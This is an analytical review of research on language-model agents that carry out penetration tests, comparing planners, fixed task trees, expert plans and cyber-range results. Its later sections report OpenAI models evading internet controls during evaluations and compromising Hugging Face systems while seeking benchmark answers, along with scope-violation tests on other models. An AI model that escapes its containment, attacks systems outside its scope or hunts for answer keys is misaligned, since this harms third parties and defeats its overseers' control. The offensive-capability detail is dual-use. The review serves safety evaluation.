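A more serious problem is that the task agents may have suited the test networks unusually well. Anthropic acknowledges, in a summary of an earlier version with ten networks, that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with those scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones. The 30 generated networks partly address this concern because nobody designed their layouts and attack paths by hand, but the same team chose the weaknesses that the generator uses. The results are therefore good evidence that Incalmo can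 handle familiar weaknesses in a new arrangement, but little evidence of how it would handle weaknesses its library lacks.

Singer and colleagues reply that this was the intended scope. Many real attackers and red teams chain together known techniques, as the Equifax attackers did, so a system limited to known vulnerabilities is still useful. Because the model names a task but not how to do it, developers can add a new agent without changing the planner. The researchers had already made alternative agents based on language models, and suggest that future ones could handle unknown vulnerabilities. They also concede that their networks had no defenders, and that they could only approximate real networks from public sources because companies keep the details secret.

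This is a fair defence of the design, but somebody still has to extend the library. A real network may contain old or unusual software that no existing agent covers. If nobody noticed the gap, Incalmo would report no route, much like a classical planner whose model lacks a fact.

### Newer models on the same networks

If Incalmo mainly makes up for models that write bad commands, better models should need it less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes running several Claude models on nine of these networks with an ordinary command line instead of Incalmo. At least one model took an asset on four of the networks, and none did on the other five. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the earlier models on almost every measure. It also made progress on the "dumbbell" networks, where each web server leads to a different database. No earlier model had succeeded on those networks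 without Incalmo. Anthropic concluded that specialised scaffolds become less necessary as models improve.

Anthropic later compared two models on the Equifax-inspired network. The older one, Sonnet 3.5, gave up without finding the target machines when it had only a command line, but took data from all 48 databases with Incalmo. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the vulnerable software from memory and wrote a working exploit unaided. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the model could copy out all the simulated personal data. But Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only two of five trials, and without Incalmo it still could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks.

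Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on eight MHBench networks of 2 to 30 machines. The model ran in CAI, the agent system that had taken nothing in Singer and colleagues' tests with older models. In 60-minute sessions, it captured 67 of 164 flags (41%). It captured every flag on the four smaller networks and 28 of 125 (22%) on the four larger ones.

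These percentages cannot be compared with Incalmo's because the networks, time limit and scoring differ. For example, on a company network of 30 machines, Opus 4.6 captured 20 of 30 flags, all on web servers and employees' computers, but never found the way into the part of the network that held the databases. Singer and colleagues count only the databases as critical assets on the corresponding network, so the same attack would have scored zero by their measure.

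Anthropic has released several models since Opus 4.6, so current models would probably do better. Their scores may also be inflated by training on MHBench, which Singer and colleagues published openly while warning that this might happen. The most useful experiment would run a current model with and without Incalmo on all 40 networks, and ideally on some new ones. None of these later tests did this, so they show that models can now do more unaided, but not whether Incalmo still helps them.

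Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added the defenders that the original study lacked. On two of the networks, they deployed language-model agents that hardened the machines and responded to intrusions while Opus 4.6 attacked. A defender on only one machine made little difference. Opus captured 4 of 6 flags on the smaller network and 18 to 21 of 30 on the larger, compared with 6 and 20 when there was no defender. When every machine had its own defender, or one defender controlled all the machines, Opus captured no flags.

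On the larger network, the defenders achieved this dramatic change by making every server unreachable. A company could not do this to its own web servers without shutting out its customers.

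## A classical planner that directs a language model

CheckMate reverses the roles in Incalmo, where a language model chooses the tasks and ordinary programs carry them out. In CheckMate, a classical planner keeps a record of the attack and works out which actions are possible next from their preconditions. A language model then carries out one action and translates the output into facts for the planner. Wang and colleagues chose this design because Claude Code was good at running and correcting individual commands but kept losing track of its plan.

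### Actions prepared in advance

CheckMate has a library of predefined actions, many of which wrap an existing tool, such as a published exploit or a scanning template. The actions' preconditions and effects refer to things like identified applications, known vulnerabilities, web addresses and passwords. When a scan identifies an application, it satisfies a precondition of every action for that application, so the planner can list them all. Without the planner's list, Claude Code often didn't look for them.

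Each action also comes with a short instruction for the executor, a language-model agent. The instruction specifies the tool and the command format, with blanks for details such as the target's address. The planner fills these in, so the model cannot invent an exploit name. The perceptor uses fixed rules to read structured output and a language model to read everything else.

### The planning loop

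The system repeats the following cycle:

1. The planner checks whether the facts it has are enough to reach the goal. If they are, the system carries out the plan.
2. If not, the planner finds every action in the library that it could reach, either immediately or after some other actions. It works out a route to each one and lists the first action of each route.
3. A language model chooses an action from this list.
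4. The executor carries it out.
5. If the action has a fixed effect, the planner adds that effect to its facts. If the effect was unknown beforehand, the perceptor reads the output and supplies the new facts.

The cycle ends when the system reaches the goal or has no actions left to try.

Suppose the visitor to the four rooms is in the hall and doesn't know where the archive key is. Searching a room has an unknown effect, so the planner cannot yet plan a way into the archive. It offers the language model three options: search the hall, walk to the office, or walk to the kitchen. The model picks the office because people often keep keys there, and on the next turn it chooses to search the room. The search reveals a key with an archive label, and the perceptor adds this to the facts. The planner can now plan the remaining steps alone: take the key, go back to the hall and open the archive.

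The language model still does some of the planning. Wang and colleagues describe its role as "a pure perceptor and a simple-task executor", but their published algorithm also has it choose among the applicable actions. In their five-round worked example, only the last action has an effect specified in advance for the planner. The earlier rounds depend on the model's choice of where to look.

The planner keeps the list of actions complete and free of those already tried. A poor choice wastes time, but the better option is still on the list in the next round. Claude Code, by contrast, could forget a promising route after leaving it. CheckMate's model could still choose one scan after another, as Claude Opus 5 did in Lovelace and colleagues' tests, but it would eventually run out of scans.

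If no actions remain, the algorithm reports that the target is unsolvable, although the library may lack the right action or the perceptor may have missed a fact.

### Effects learned at run time

To allow for scans, CheckMate leaves an action's effect blank and fills it in after the action runs. Wang and colleagues call this "classical planning+".

The general idea is much older than language models. In the 1990s, *The XII Planner*, by Weld, Golden and Etzioni, described a planner that alternated between planning and acting because its information was incomplete. *On Continual Planning with Runtime Variables* (2011) proposed placeholders for observations that a planner cannot know in advance, since planning for every possible observation is often too hard. Miller and colleagues applied similar reasoning to Caldera. CheckMate's main addition is a language model that can turn untidy text into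 facts.

Blank effects limit how far the planner can look ahead. Caldera's planner could plan past a scan by using placeholders for undiscovered machines. In CheckMate's published algorithm, an action with a blank effect contributes nothing until it has run, so the planner cannot determine why a scan might be useful. It also lacks the probabilities that a POMDP planner would use to compare two scans. The language model has to compensate for both limitations.

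Wrong facts are a more serious problem. The XII planner allowed for missing information but assumed that the information it had was correct. That assumption fails when a language model misreads an error message. CheckMate's published loop adds facts but never removes them, so a mistaken fact or an expired password would stay in the record. When an action has a fixed effect, the loop adds that effect without checking the output, so a failed action could count as a success. The software may include checks that the published algorithm lacks, but the paper describes none and does not measure how often the perceptor is wrong.

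### A test on 120 vulnerable applications

Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable applications. Each application runs in a container, an isolated package with the software it needs. The researchers drew 120 containers at random and removed identifying names so that a system could not recognise them as Vulhub targets. They avoided puzzle-like hacking challenges, whose published solutions are probably in the models' training data. Vulhub's vulnerabilities are public too, so the models may have known many of them.

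The researchers compared each run by hand with the known solution and recorded which of eleven milestones it reached. The first four go from finding the target's services to obtaining an exploit. The next three are a successful exploit, the ability to run any command, and an interactive session with an ordinary user's rights. The last four cover administrator rights, movement to other machines, and stolen credentials or data. Many targets may offer no way to reach these last four because each container holds a single vulnerable application, so the seventh milestone, the interactive session, is the most useful measure of success.

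Wang and colleagues ran the existing systems with these models:

| System | Model | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | o4-mini | Fell sharply after the first milestone |
| CAI | o4-mini | Less than PentestAgent |
| PentestAgent | o4-mini | Nothing beyond the fourth milestone |
| Codex | o4-mini | Basic scanning only |
| Gemini Code Assist | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic scanning only |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | Strong up to the seventh milestone |

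The paper names a further baseline, AutoPentester, but gives no results for it.

The three purpose-built systems ran on OpenAI's small o4-mini, which the paper describes as the most powerful model each supported. Claude Code had a much stronger model, so its lead over them is not a fair test of its design. To separate the effect of the model from that of the agent, the researchers ran Claude Code with o4-mini, and Sonnet 4.5 with a different agent called OpenInterpreter. Neither combination reached the third milestone, confirming an exploitable weakness.

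With o4-mini, PentestAgent got further than Claude Code did, which suggests that a specialised scaffold can help a weak model. The altered systems sometimes stopped to ask a person what to do next, and the test rules did not allow anyone to advise them. This may explain why Sonnet 4.5 failed completely in OpenInterpreter.

CheckMate reached the seventh milestone in 88% of its attempts, or about 106 of the 120 targets if it attempted each once. Wang and colleagues report that it improved on Claude Code's success rate by over 20%, but they do not say whether this is in percentage points or a relative increase. If the figure refers to the seventh milestone, Claude Code's rate was at most 68% in the first case and 73% in the second. With this many targets, chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

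### Cost, time and consistency

To compare efficiency, Wang and colleagues selected 20 tasks that both CheckMate and Claude Code could complete and ran both with the same model. CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes per task. That is 53% and 54% less than Claude Code, which therefore averaged about $1.45 and 17 minutes. They attribute the lower cost to the planner, which reasons without generating text that the user pays for.

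In the three-run test, CheckMate succeeded every time on all of the tasks, while Claude Code did so on only 75% of them. CheckMate's cost and time also varied less between runs. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.129 for CheckMate's cost and 0.451 for Claude Code's. For time, it was 0.093 and 0.325. This consistency would help a company that runs the same test every month, because a changed result would be more likely to reflect a change in its network. But the paper does not give the number of tasks in this comparison. If it was the same 20, the difference in reliability is five tasks, all chosen because CheckMate could solve them.

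Comparing only tasks that both systems solved also leaves out failed runs, which can be expensive. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, measured these costs for the coding agent Codex on XBOW's 104 web challenges. With GPT-5.5, a successful run cost $0.44 on average and a failed one $3.47. CheckMate's failures could be costly because CheckMate keeps going until it has tried every available action. Its cost saving over a whole set of targets might therefore be larger or smaller than 53%.

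### How much the planner contributes

CheckMate uses a new planner for the planning that Claude Code does itself, and it also adds a library of prepared actions, so either change could explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by testing two modified versions of Claude Code. One could search a database describing more than 14,000 exploits, scripts and templates. The other kept its plan in a structured file and updated it after every command. Each system ran each of 20 tasks three times.

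| System | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| CheckMate | $0.56 | 6.9 min |
| Claude Code with a tool database | $0.86 | 11.8 min |
| Claude Code with a structured plan | $1.11 | 10.6 min |
| Claude Code | $1.43 | 12.7 min |

With the database but no formal planner, Claude Code achieved about two-thirds of CheckMate's cost saving but only about a sixth of its time saving. Better knowledge of tools therefore seems to account for much of the lower cost, while the faster runs seem to come mostly from something else, either the planner or the ready-made commands.

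The study did not test Claude Code with the same predefined actions and no planner, which would have separated the effect of the actions from that of the planner. It also did not replace the language model's choice among applicable actions with a fixed rule or a random pick. All four systems broke in at least once, so this comparison measures efficiency and cannot show which part of CheckMate allowed it to solve more targets.

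Older formal planners are missing from the comparison too. Wang and colleagues excluded them because they lacked reproducible software or could not run automatically, and excluded ChainReactor because it only looks for ways to gain administrator rights. Caldera is available and can replan, but according to *Bounty Hunter*, it only handles actions after the initial break-in, so it could not have attempted most of this test. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave the study with no direct evidence that CheckMate is better than a formal planner working alone, since it compares CheckMate only with language-model agents.

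Testing on single applications probably understates some benefits of planning, because a single application seldom requires the long chains of dependent steps on which a language model's plans tend to fail. On a network of many machines, however, the planner would also have far more actions to consider, and the perceptor would have more opportunities to attach a fact to the wrong machine. Wang and colleagues' results don't show whether the added benefits would outweigh these difficulties.

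The baseline is also from late 2025. Dhakal and colleagues found that Codex's average success rate rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 92.3% with GPT-5.5, with no change to the agent itself. They also compared Codex with published results for two specialised systems that used similar models and led by 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points, but the original teams had run those systems under other conditions. The targets differ from Vulhub's, but a better model evidently can improve a plain agent by more than CheckMate's reported lead. Deng and colleagues found that their own planning method helped with every model they tested, so a planner may remain useful, but CheckMate's exact advantage over Claude Code is out of date.

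### Aurora: planning an attack on a known network

In *From Sands to Mansions*, an overlapping research team (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model at an earlier stage. Their system, Aurora, prepares realistic attacks for testing intrusion detectors. A language model reads the documentation of existing attack tools and writes the preconditions and effects of each action, using only a fixed vocabulary of predicates. Aurora discards any action that does not fit. A classical planner then chains the actions together, and a generated program carries out the attack.

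This automates much of the work that, as *CVE2AP* notes, people who know both security and planning usually do by hand. Aurora obtained 5,555 actions from five tools. At the reported average of $0.029 per action, processing them with the language model cost about $160.

Aurora plans in up to 12 stages, such as gaining access and collecting data, and carries the facts from each stage into the next. It imitates a particular group of attackers by giving higher rewards to actions that resemble those in a report about the group. If an action fails during the attack, Aurora removes it and plans that stage again, or skips the stage if no other route exists. It needs a description of the network's software, layout and vulnerabilities from the start, so it cannot simulate an outsider exploring an unfamiliar network.

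The researchers generated 250 attacks from 250 reports, averaging 55.2 steps each. In 99.4% of the steps, the action used or affected something, such as a file, that another step also involved. The figure was 93.4% for attacks written by MITRE's experts and 54.6% for Caldera's. This is good evidence that Aurora's attacks are coherent, though the measure favours a planner that links actions through such things. The best of three intrusion detectors tested on the attacks had a true-positive rate of only 48%. All three did worse on these attacks than on older test data, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the older scores.

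In a sample of 150 actions translated by the language model, the preconditions exactly matched those written by people for 93% of the actions, and the effects matched for 86%. Both therefore matched for between 79% and 86% of the actions. Some errors arose because the vocabulary could not express that one command of a particular tool must come before another.

Varunsegar (2026), in *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques*, found a similar gap in a small study based on Aurora's method. The study covered 16 techniques with a simpler vocabulary, and checking led to corrections in 11% of the language model's translations. At first, the vocabulary did not distinguish between holding administrator rights and being able to use them from another machine. A plan based on it passed every formal check but would have failed in practice, because Windows restricts those rights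 by default when someone logs in remotely. Varunsegar found the missing condition by running the same action twice and changing only that restriction.

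## Goals and task order set by people

People always give an automated red team its final goal before it starts. They may also set intermediate goals and specify how to prove they have been met, fix the order of the tasks, list the permitted actions, and define the limits of the target. Each of these choices guards against a different failure.

| What a person fixes | Example for the visitor to the four rooms | Failure it should prevent |
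|---|---|---|
| Final goal | Reach the archive | Working towards something else, or stopping early |
| Intermediate goals with proof | Show the key before claiming to have it | Building later steps on a false success |
| Order of tasks | Search the office before trying the archive door | Skipping steps, or exploring without end |
| Permitted actions | Open doors, but don't break them | Damaging the target |
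| Limits of the target | Stay on this floor | Attacking systems whose owner has not agreed to a test |

Designers often combine several of these, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. A list of tasks in a fixed order, for example, also tells the agent what there is to find.

### Ordering constraints and proof of completion

An ordering constraint is a rule, set by a person or a fixed framework, that one task must be finished before another starts. Suppose the visitor has four tasks: search the kitchen, search the office, take the key and open the archive. Without any rules, there are 4! = 24 possible orders. If the last three tasks must happen in the order given, four orders remain, because the visitor can still search the kitchen at any point. If the rules fix the order of all four tasks, only one order remains.

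Ordering constraints resemble the preconditions of a classical planner, but they require earlier tasks to be completed, whereas preconditions require only that certain facts be true. For example, if the only precondition for opening the archive is holding the key, a visitor who is handed the key in the hall can open the archive immediately. With an ordering constraint that puts searching the office before opening the archive, the same visitor would still have to search the office first.

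An ordering constraint works only if the system can tell when a task is finished. If the model alone decides this, it can move on from a task it wrongly judged complete. The newer version of PentestGPT that Lovelace and colleagues tested therefore lets the model choose the order but uses a program to check the evidence of completion. The model proposes one task at a time, stating its target, the condition for completing it and the tasks it depends on. The program checks the proposal before anything runs, and afterwards accepts an observation only if its text exactly matches a continuous piece of real output.

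The starting instructions gave this version the objective and the target's name, operating system and address, but no attack plan. With Claude Opus 4.8, it succeeded on all three practice machines, which suggests that a strong model does not need people to set the task order for targets of that size. A constraint on task order might have helped on the longer target, where Claude Opus 5 kept exploring.

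### A task tree fixed in advance

Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues tested a stricter design in *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees*, published in September 2025. They selected 30 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and arranged them in a tree that the model cannot extend. ATT&CK does not put its techniques in order, so the researchers based the order on a published framework and on the related techniques named on each technique's page. They left out social engineering, cloud systems, hardware and anything an attacker does after gaining administrator rights.

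A program stores the tree. Each task has a description, a status, a list of findings and a list of tasks that may follow it. The system then works through the tree as follows:

1. The model writes commands for the current task, and a person runs them.
2. The model summarises the output and recommends whether to mark the task as completed.
3. If the task is complete, the model chooses the next one from the list of permitted successors.
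4. If the task has failed, the model returns to the previous list and chooses again, without the failed task. Five invalid commands count as a failure.

Nakano and colleagues compared this system with the original PentestGPT, in which the model writes its own tree. Both attacked ten practice machines from the training platform HackTheBox (four easy, four medium and two hard), with 103 subtasks in total.

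| Model | Tree | Subtasks completed | Queries per completed subtask | Machines finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Model's own | 13.5% | 13 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed | 71.8% | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Model's own | 16.5% | 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Fixed | 72.8% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | Model's own | 75.7% | 19 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | Fixed | 78.6% | 7 | 5 |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its totals for GPT-4 are 72 and 75 subtasks, but the results for the ten machines add up to 78 and 81, which match the percentages. According to the abstract, the self-guided system needed 86%, 119% and 206% more queries with the three models, but the averages in the table imply about 30%, 56% and 171%. The fixed tree does better on all of these figures, and the inconsistencies don't affect the main pattern.

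The fixed tree helped two models a great deal but the third, GPT-4, very little. With it, GPT-4 completed three more of the 103 subtasks and no additional machines, though its total number of queries fell from 1,334 to 530. Prompts were about equally long in both systems, so fewer queries should mean a lower cost.

### Why the gain depends on the model

The smaller models seem to have failed at maintaining the tree before their skill at attacking mattered much. Nakano and colleagues report that the self-guided system often rebuilt its tree from scratch and lost track of its progress. They ended a run after three repetitive or unhelpful replies in a row. On at least half of the machines, self-guided Llama completed only one subtask. When a program maintained the tree, the same model completed most of the subtasks, so it must have been able to carry out many of the individual steps. GPT-4 could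 already maintain a usable tree, so it had less to gain from the program.

With the fixed tree, all three models finished the same four machines. On each of the two hard machines, all three stopped after the same number of subtasks as GPT-4 did with its own tree. The researchers attribute this to an obscure vulnerability on one machine and the need for advanced tool features on the other, and a better task order would not give a model knowledge of either.

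The study did not separately test the new system's two changes, fixing the task order and storing the record outside the model. A program that stored the model's own tree might have been enough to help Llama too. PentestGPT may also have suited GPT-4 unusually well, because its designers had worked around that model's limits.

Elsewhere, guidance has helped a stronger model more than weaker ones. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) reports that guidance raised GPT-4o's success rate from 42% to 67%. With the same guidance, Llama 3.1 8B solved only one more case and Qwen2.5 7B stayed at 8%. The small models didn't know enough about penetration testing to act on the guidance. When the researchers combined it with their other techniques, both small models reached 67%.

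The two results are compatible if a plan helps a model only when poor planning limits its performance. Llama 3 could do many of the steps on HackTheBox but did not keep track of its progress. In the Linux tests, the small models could identify roughly what to try but could not carry it out. A model that can both plan and act gains little from help with either, apart from saving time.

Nakano and colleagues expect improvements in planning to favour freer agents, since their own system cannot use a technique that is missing from its tree. They still see two uses for a fixed tree. It can support small models, and it can keep an audit within one particular attacker's methods, which adversary emulation requires however good the model is.

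### An expert's plan in two scenarios

In *Autonomous Adversary* (May 2026), Mamun and colleagues tested a human-written plan on a longer attack with newer models. They built an isolated Windows network of several machines. The attacker starts with access to one machine and has to read a protected file on another. The first scenario has nine ordered tasks and a fairly direct route. The second has ten tasks and requires several moves between machines, each depending on earlier ones.

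A language model acts as the planner, and an executor carries out its commands on the network. A second copy of the same model judges whether each task meets its stated condition. The study compared three operating modes:

- In the expert-defined mode, the model receives a person's list of tasks in a fixed order, with a test of completion for each.
- In the self-scaffolded mode, it receives the goal and some background information, and writes its own list of tasks and tests.
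- In the fully autonomous mode, it receives only the goal and what it can see from its starting machine. It explores, builds a graph of the network and then plans.

The table shows the tasks completed out of the tasks on the list. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Scenario and model | Expert's plan | Own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 |
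| First: Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 |
| First: GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 |
| First: Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 |
| First: DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | – |
| Second: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Second: Claude Opus 4.5 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| Second: GPT-5.1 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Second: Gemini 3 Pro | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |

In the first scenario, three models completed the expert's whole plan in 17 to 33 minutes, using 129,000 to 190,000 tokens. Sonnet 4.5's autonomous run took 199 minutes and about 1.25 million tokens. In the second scenario, no model got past six of the ten tasks, even with the plan. With the plan, GPT-5.1 used 689,000 tokens to complete five of the expert's tasks, more than twice as many as in its autonomous run.

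Mamun and colleagues conclude that expert plans raise completion rates. They compare the models to junior operators who can follow explicit instructions, and call the expert's plan a "governance mechanism" that makes behaviour more repeatable but less autonomous.

### Whether the plan caused the difference

The completion rates are hard to compare because each mode has a different list of tasks. Outside the expert-defined mode, agents wrote their own lists of 9 to 20 tasks for the same goal. An agent can raise its percentage by splitting an easy stage into many tasks. An agent that completes ten trivial tasks but fails the one that achieves the goal scores 10 out of 11. An agent can also lower its percentage by listing three alternative routes when it needs only one.

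Reaching the final goal is a fairer measure, because the goal is the same in every mode. In the first scenario, three models reached it with the expert's plan. The paper describes one success without the plan, by Opus 4.5 in the self-scaffolded mode. Sonnet completed 16 tasks in its autonomous run but never gained access to the final target. These results still favour the plan, but they come from only five models and one fairly easy route.

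All the figures come from the best of several runs, so 9 out of 9 means that a model completed the plan at least once. The paper gives neither averages nor the number of runs. Choosing the best run usually favors the more variable method, and the researchers say that the two freer modes varied more, so a typical run might show a larger advantage for the plan. But best-run figures cannot support the claim that a plan makes an agent more repeatable, because they don't show how much its runs differ.

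Gemini 3 Pro's results do not fit the paper's conclusion well. In the first scenario, it completed 33% of the expert's tasks, 56% of its own in the self-scaffolded mode and 36% in the autonomous mode. Gemini's own nine tasks differed from the expert's nine, so these percentages are weak evidence and do not show that the plan hurt its performance. DeepSeek's low scores are also uninformative, because some of its failures came from errors at the company hosting the model.

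Scoring quality also differs between modes. The researchers checked all the judge's verdicts by hand in the expert-defined runs, but report no such check for the other two modes.

Even if the plan did help, the order of its tasks may not have been the reason. The expert knew the network and wrote tasks that led to its weaknesses, while an autonomous agent had to discover them. The benchmark *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests agents with different levels of hints. For attacks that continue after the first break-in, telling agents the network's layout did not raise the average best-of-three success rate, but adding hints about the vulnerabilities raised it by 13%. For attacks on web applications, most of the gain came from telling agents which pages were vulnerable. An expert's plan can contain much the same information as these hints, so a fair test of ordering would give every agent the expert's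 tasks and let some of them choose the order.

### When a fixed order gets in the way

Even with a good plan, an agent needs commands that work. In one run of the first scenario, a single task took nine attempts, 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens. Mamun and colleagues found that failures were concentrated where agents had to keep a stable connection to the right machine, or obtain login details and use them correctly. They say agents often had less trouble forming a plan than carrying it out and checking the result. This fits the second scenario, where the models failed despite having a complete plan.

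Two runs in the self-scaffolded mode show how a rule that the agent must finish one task before starting the next can help or hurt. In one, Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes looking for login details and found none. The judge marked the tasks as unfinished, but Sonnet carried on as if it had the access it needed. It tried an old password on a new machine, where the password was invalid, and the run ended short of the goal. The rule would have prevented this mistake.

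The same rule would have stopped the most successful run in that mode. Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 tasks, failing only to obtain an administrator's login details, which its plan required. It then found another way to read the protected file. The paper lists this run as 100% successful in one table and as 19 out of 20 in another.

A rule based on evidence could distinguish the two runs. Mamun and colleagues recommend letting an agent advance only when it has checkable evidence that it has reached the state it claims. Requiring the agent to have what its next action needs would stop Sonnet from proceeding with an untested password but let Opus take a route that needs no administrator's login. CheckMate uses preconditions in a similar way. A fixed order is simpler to write and easier to audit, but it is limited by the expert's knowledge of the possible routes.

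### Limits on scope and the Hugging Face intrusion

Even an agent that never makes a planning mistake needs limits on what it may attack, because the owner's permission covers only certain systems. An ordering constraint does not set these limits. For example, an agent that must obtain a password before entering a server could take it from another company's machine and still satisfy the constraint.

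In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI states in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

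The models attacked Hugging Face, without being told to, while looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a benchmark they were working on that tests whether a model can turn software vulnerabilities into working exploits. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks, out of 898 in the benchmark, that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the intrusion. OpenAI concludes that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and that some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort.

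A fixed goal can create a problem if the agent has no acceptable way to report failure. Demanding proof of success does not solve this, because the agent may look for the proof in the wrong place. The person who sets the goal also needs to say when the agent should stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

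### Testing whether a model stays within its scope

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model respects unstated limits. The company took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test infrastructure, outside the assigned target. Reaching this copy took about as much effort as solving one of the benchmark's easier tasks. A model passes if it leaves the infrastructure alone, however often its permitted attempts fail.

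OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort and without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the hidden copy in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48.2%. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the hidden copy and solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

This is a large improvement on a test that resembles a real failure. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on hidden answers of this kind, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result covers only two planted services and one type of task, and OpenAI cautions that it does not show Astra would respect every boundary. A success rate of 1.3% implies at least 75 runs, and if there were only 75, seeing no attacks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

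A second test in the system card had a less reassuring result. AISI placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses to its actions, so it could not reach any real system. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, in some cases by attacking simulated open-source projects. This fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

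Stating the limit clearly therefore made a great difference and took almost no effort. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered scope in its reasoning every time, and often went ahead anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated replies. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated. AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour, so the rates may be different on real systems.

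A rate of 0.4% is low for a single run, but if each run carried that risk independently, a company would have a 33% chance of at least one violation in 100 runs. AISI designed its scenarios to be difficult, so ordinary tests may carry less risk. Still, an instruction alone is a weak safeguard when a single violation could damage someone else's systems.

Software outside the model can enforce the same limits. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026) proposes a configuration that is set before the test and restricts an agent to certain network addresses and tools. Its system records which agent ran each command and at what stage, so people can trace a violation afterwards. For Astra, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on network and tool access, and monitors that can trigger a security response and interrupt risky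 activity. The Hugging Face intrusion began in an environment that already restricted internet access, so a company that relies on such barriers needs to test them against the agent they are supposed to contain.

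## What frontier models achieve without a separate planner

Nobody gave the models that attacked Hugging Face a plan, but a single accident is poor evidence of how often such an attack would succeed. Controlled tests are a better measure of how far the strongest models get when they choose every step, with no classical planner, fixed task tree or expert's list to guide them.

AISI has built a series of cyber ranges. Its reports on the first two compare models and token budgets and mention no external planner. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the scaffold for its shorter tasks as simple and reports that this lowers the models' scores.

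### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The first range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with 4 subnetworks and about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and exploits a chain of vulnerabilities in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) reports that early models made little progress, with GPT-4o averaging 1.7 steps on a budget of 10 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 steps with the same budget and about 16 with 100 million tokens.

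Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. The table covers runs with up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Runs | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 each | 0 |
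| GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 | 10 each | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 10 | 6 |

Most of the first Mythos runs were probably not far ahead of earlier models. If 3 of the 10 runs completed all 32 steps and the average across all 10 was 22 steps, the other 7 averaged about 18, close to Opus 4.6's average of 16. Mythos seems to have got past an obstacle midway through the attack in a few runs and stopped near it in the rest.

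Again, a model that did well on individual tasks did not complete a full attack. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks but never finished The Last Ones.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that one cannot tell from such a record whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or could not sustain a long attack. An external planner might fix only the second problem.

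Six of AISI's shorter tasks would each take a human expert between 8 and 12 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. These models can evidently keep working on one long problem without losing track of it. Their failures on The Last Ones, where they had 40 times as many tokens, may therefore come from the demands of working across a network, such as carrying findings from one machine to another, or from a particular step they could not perform. This evidence is weak because AISI timed few human experts on these six tasks.

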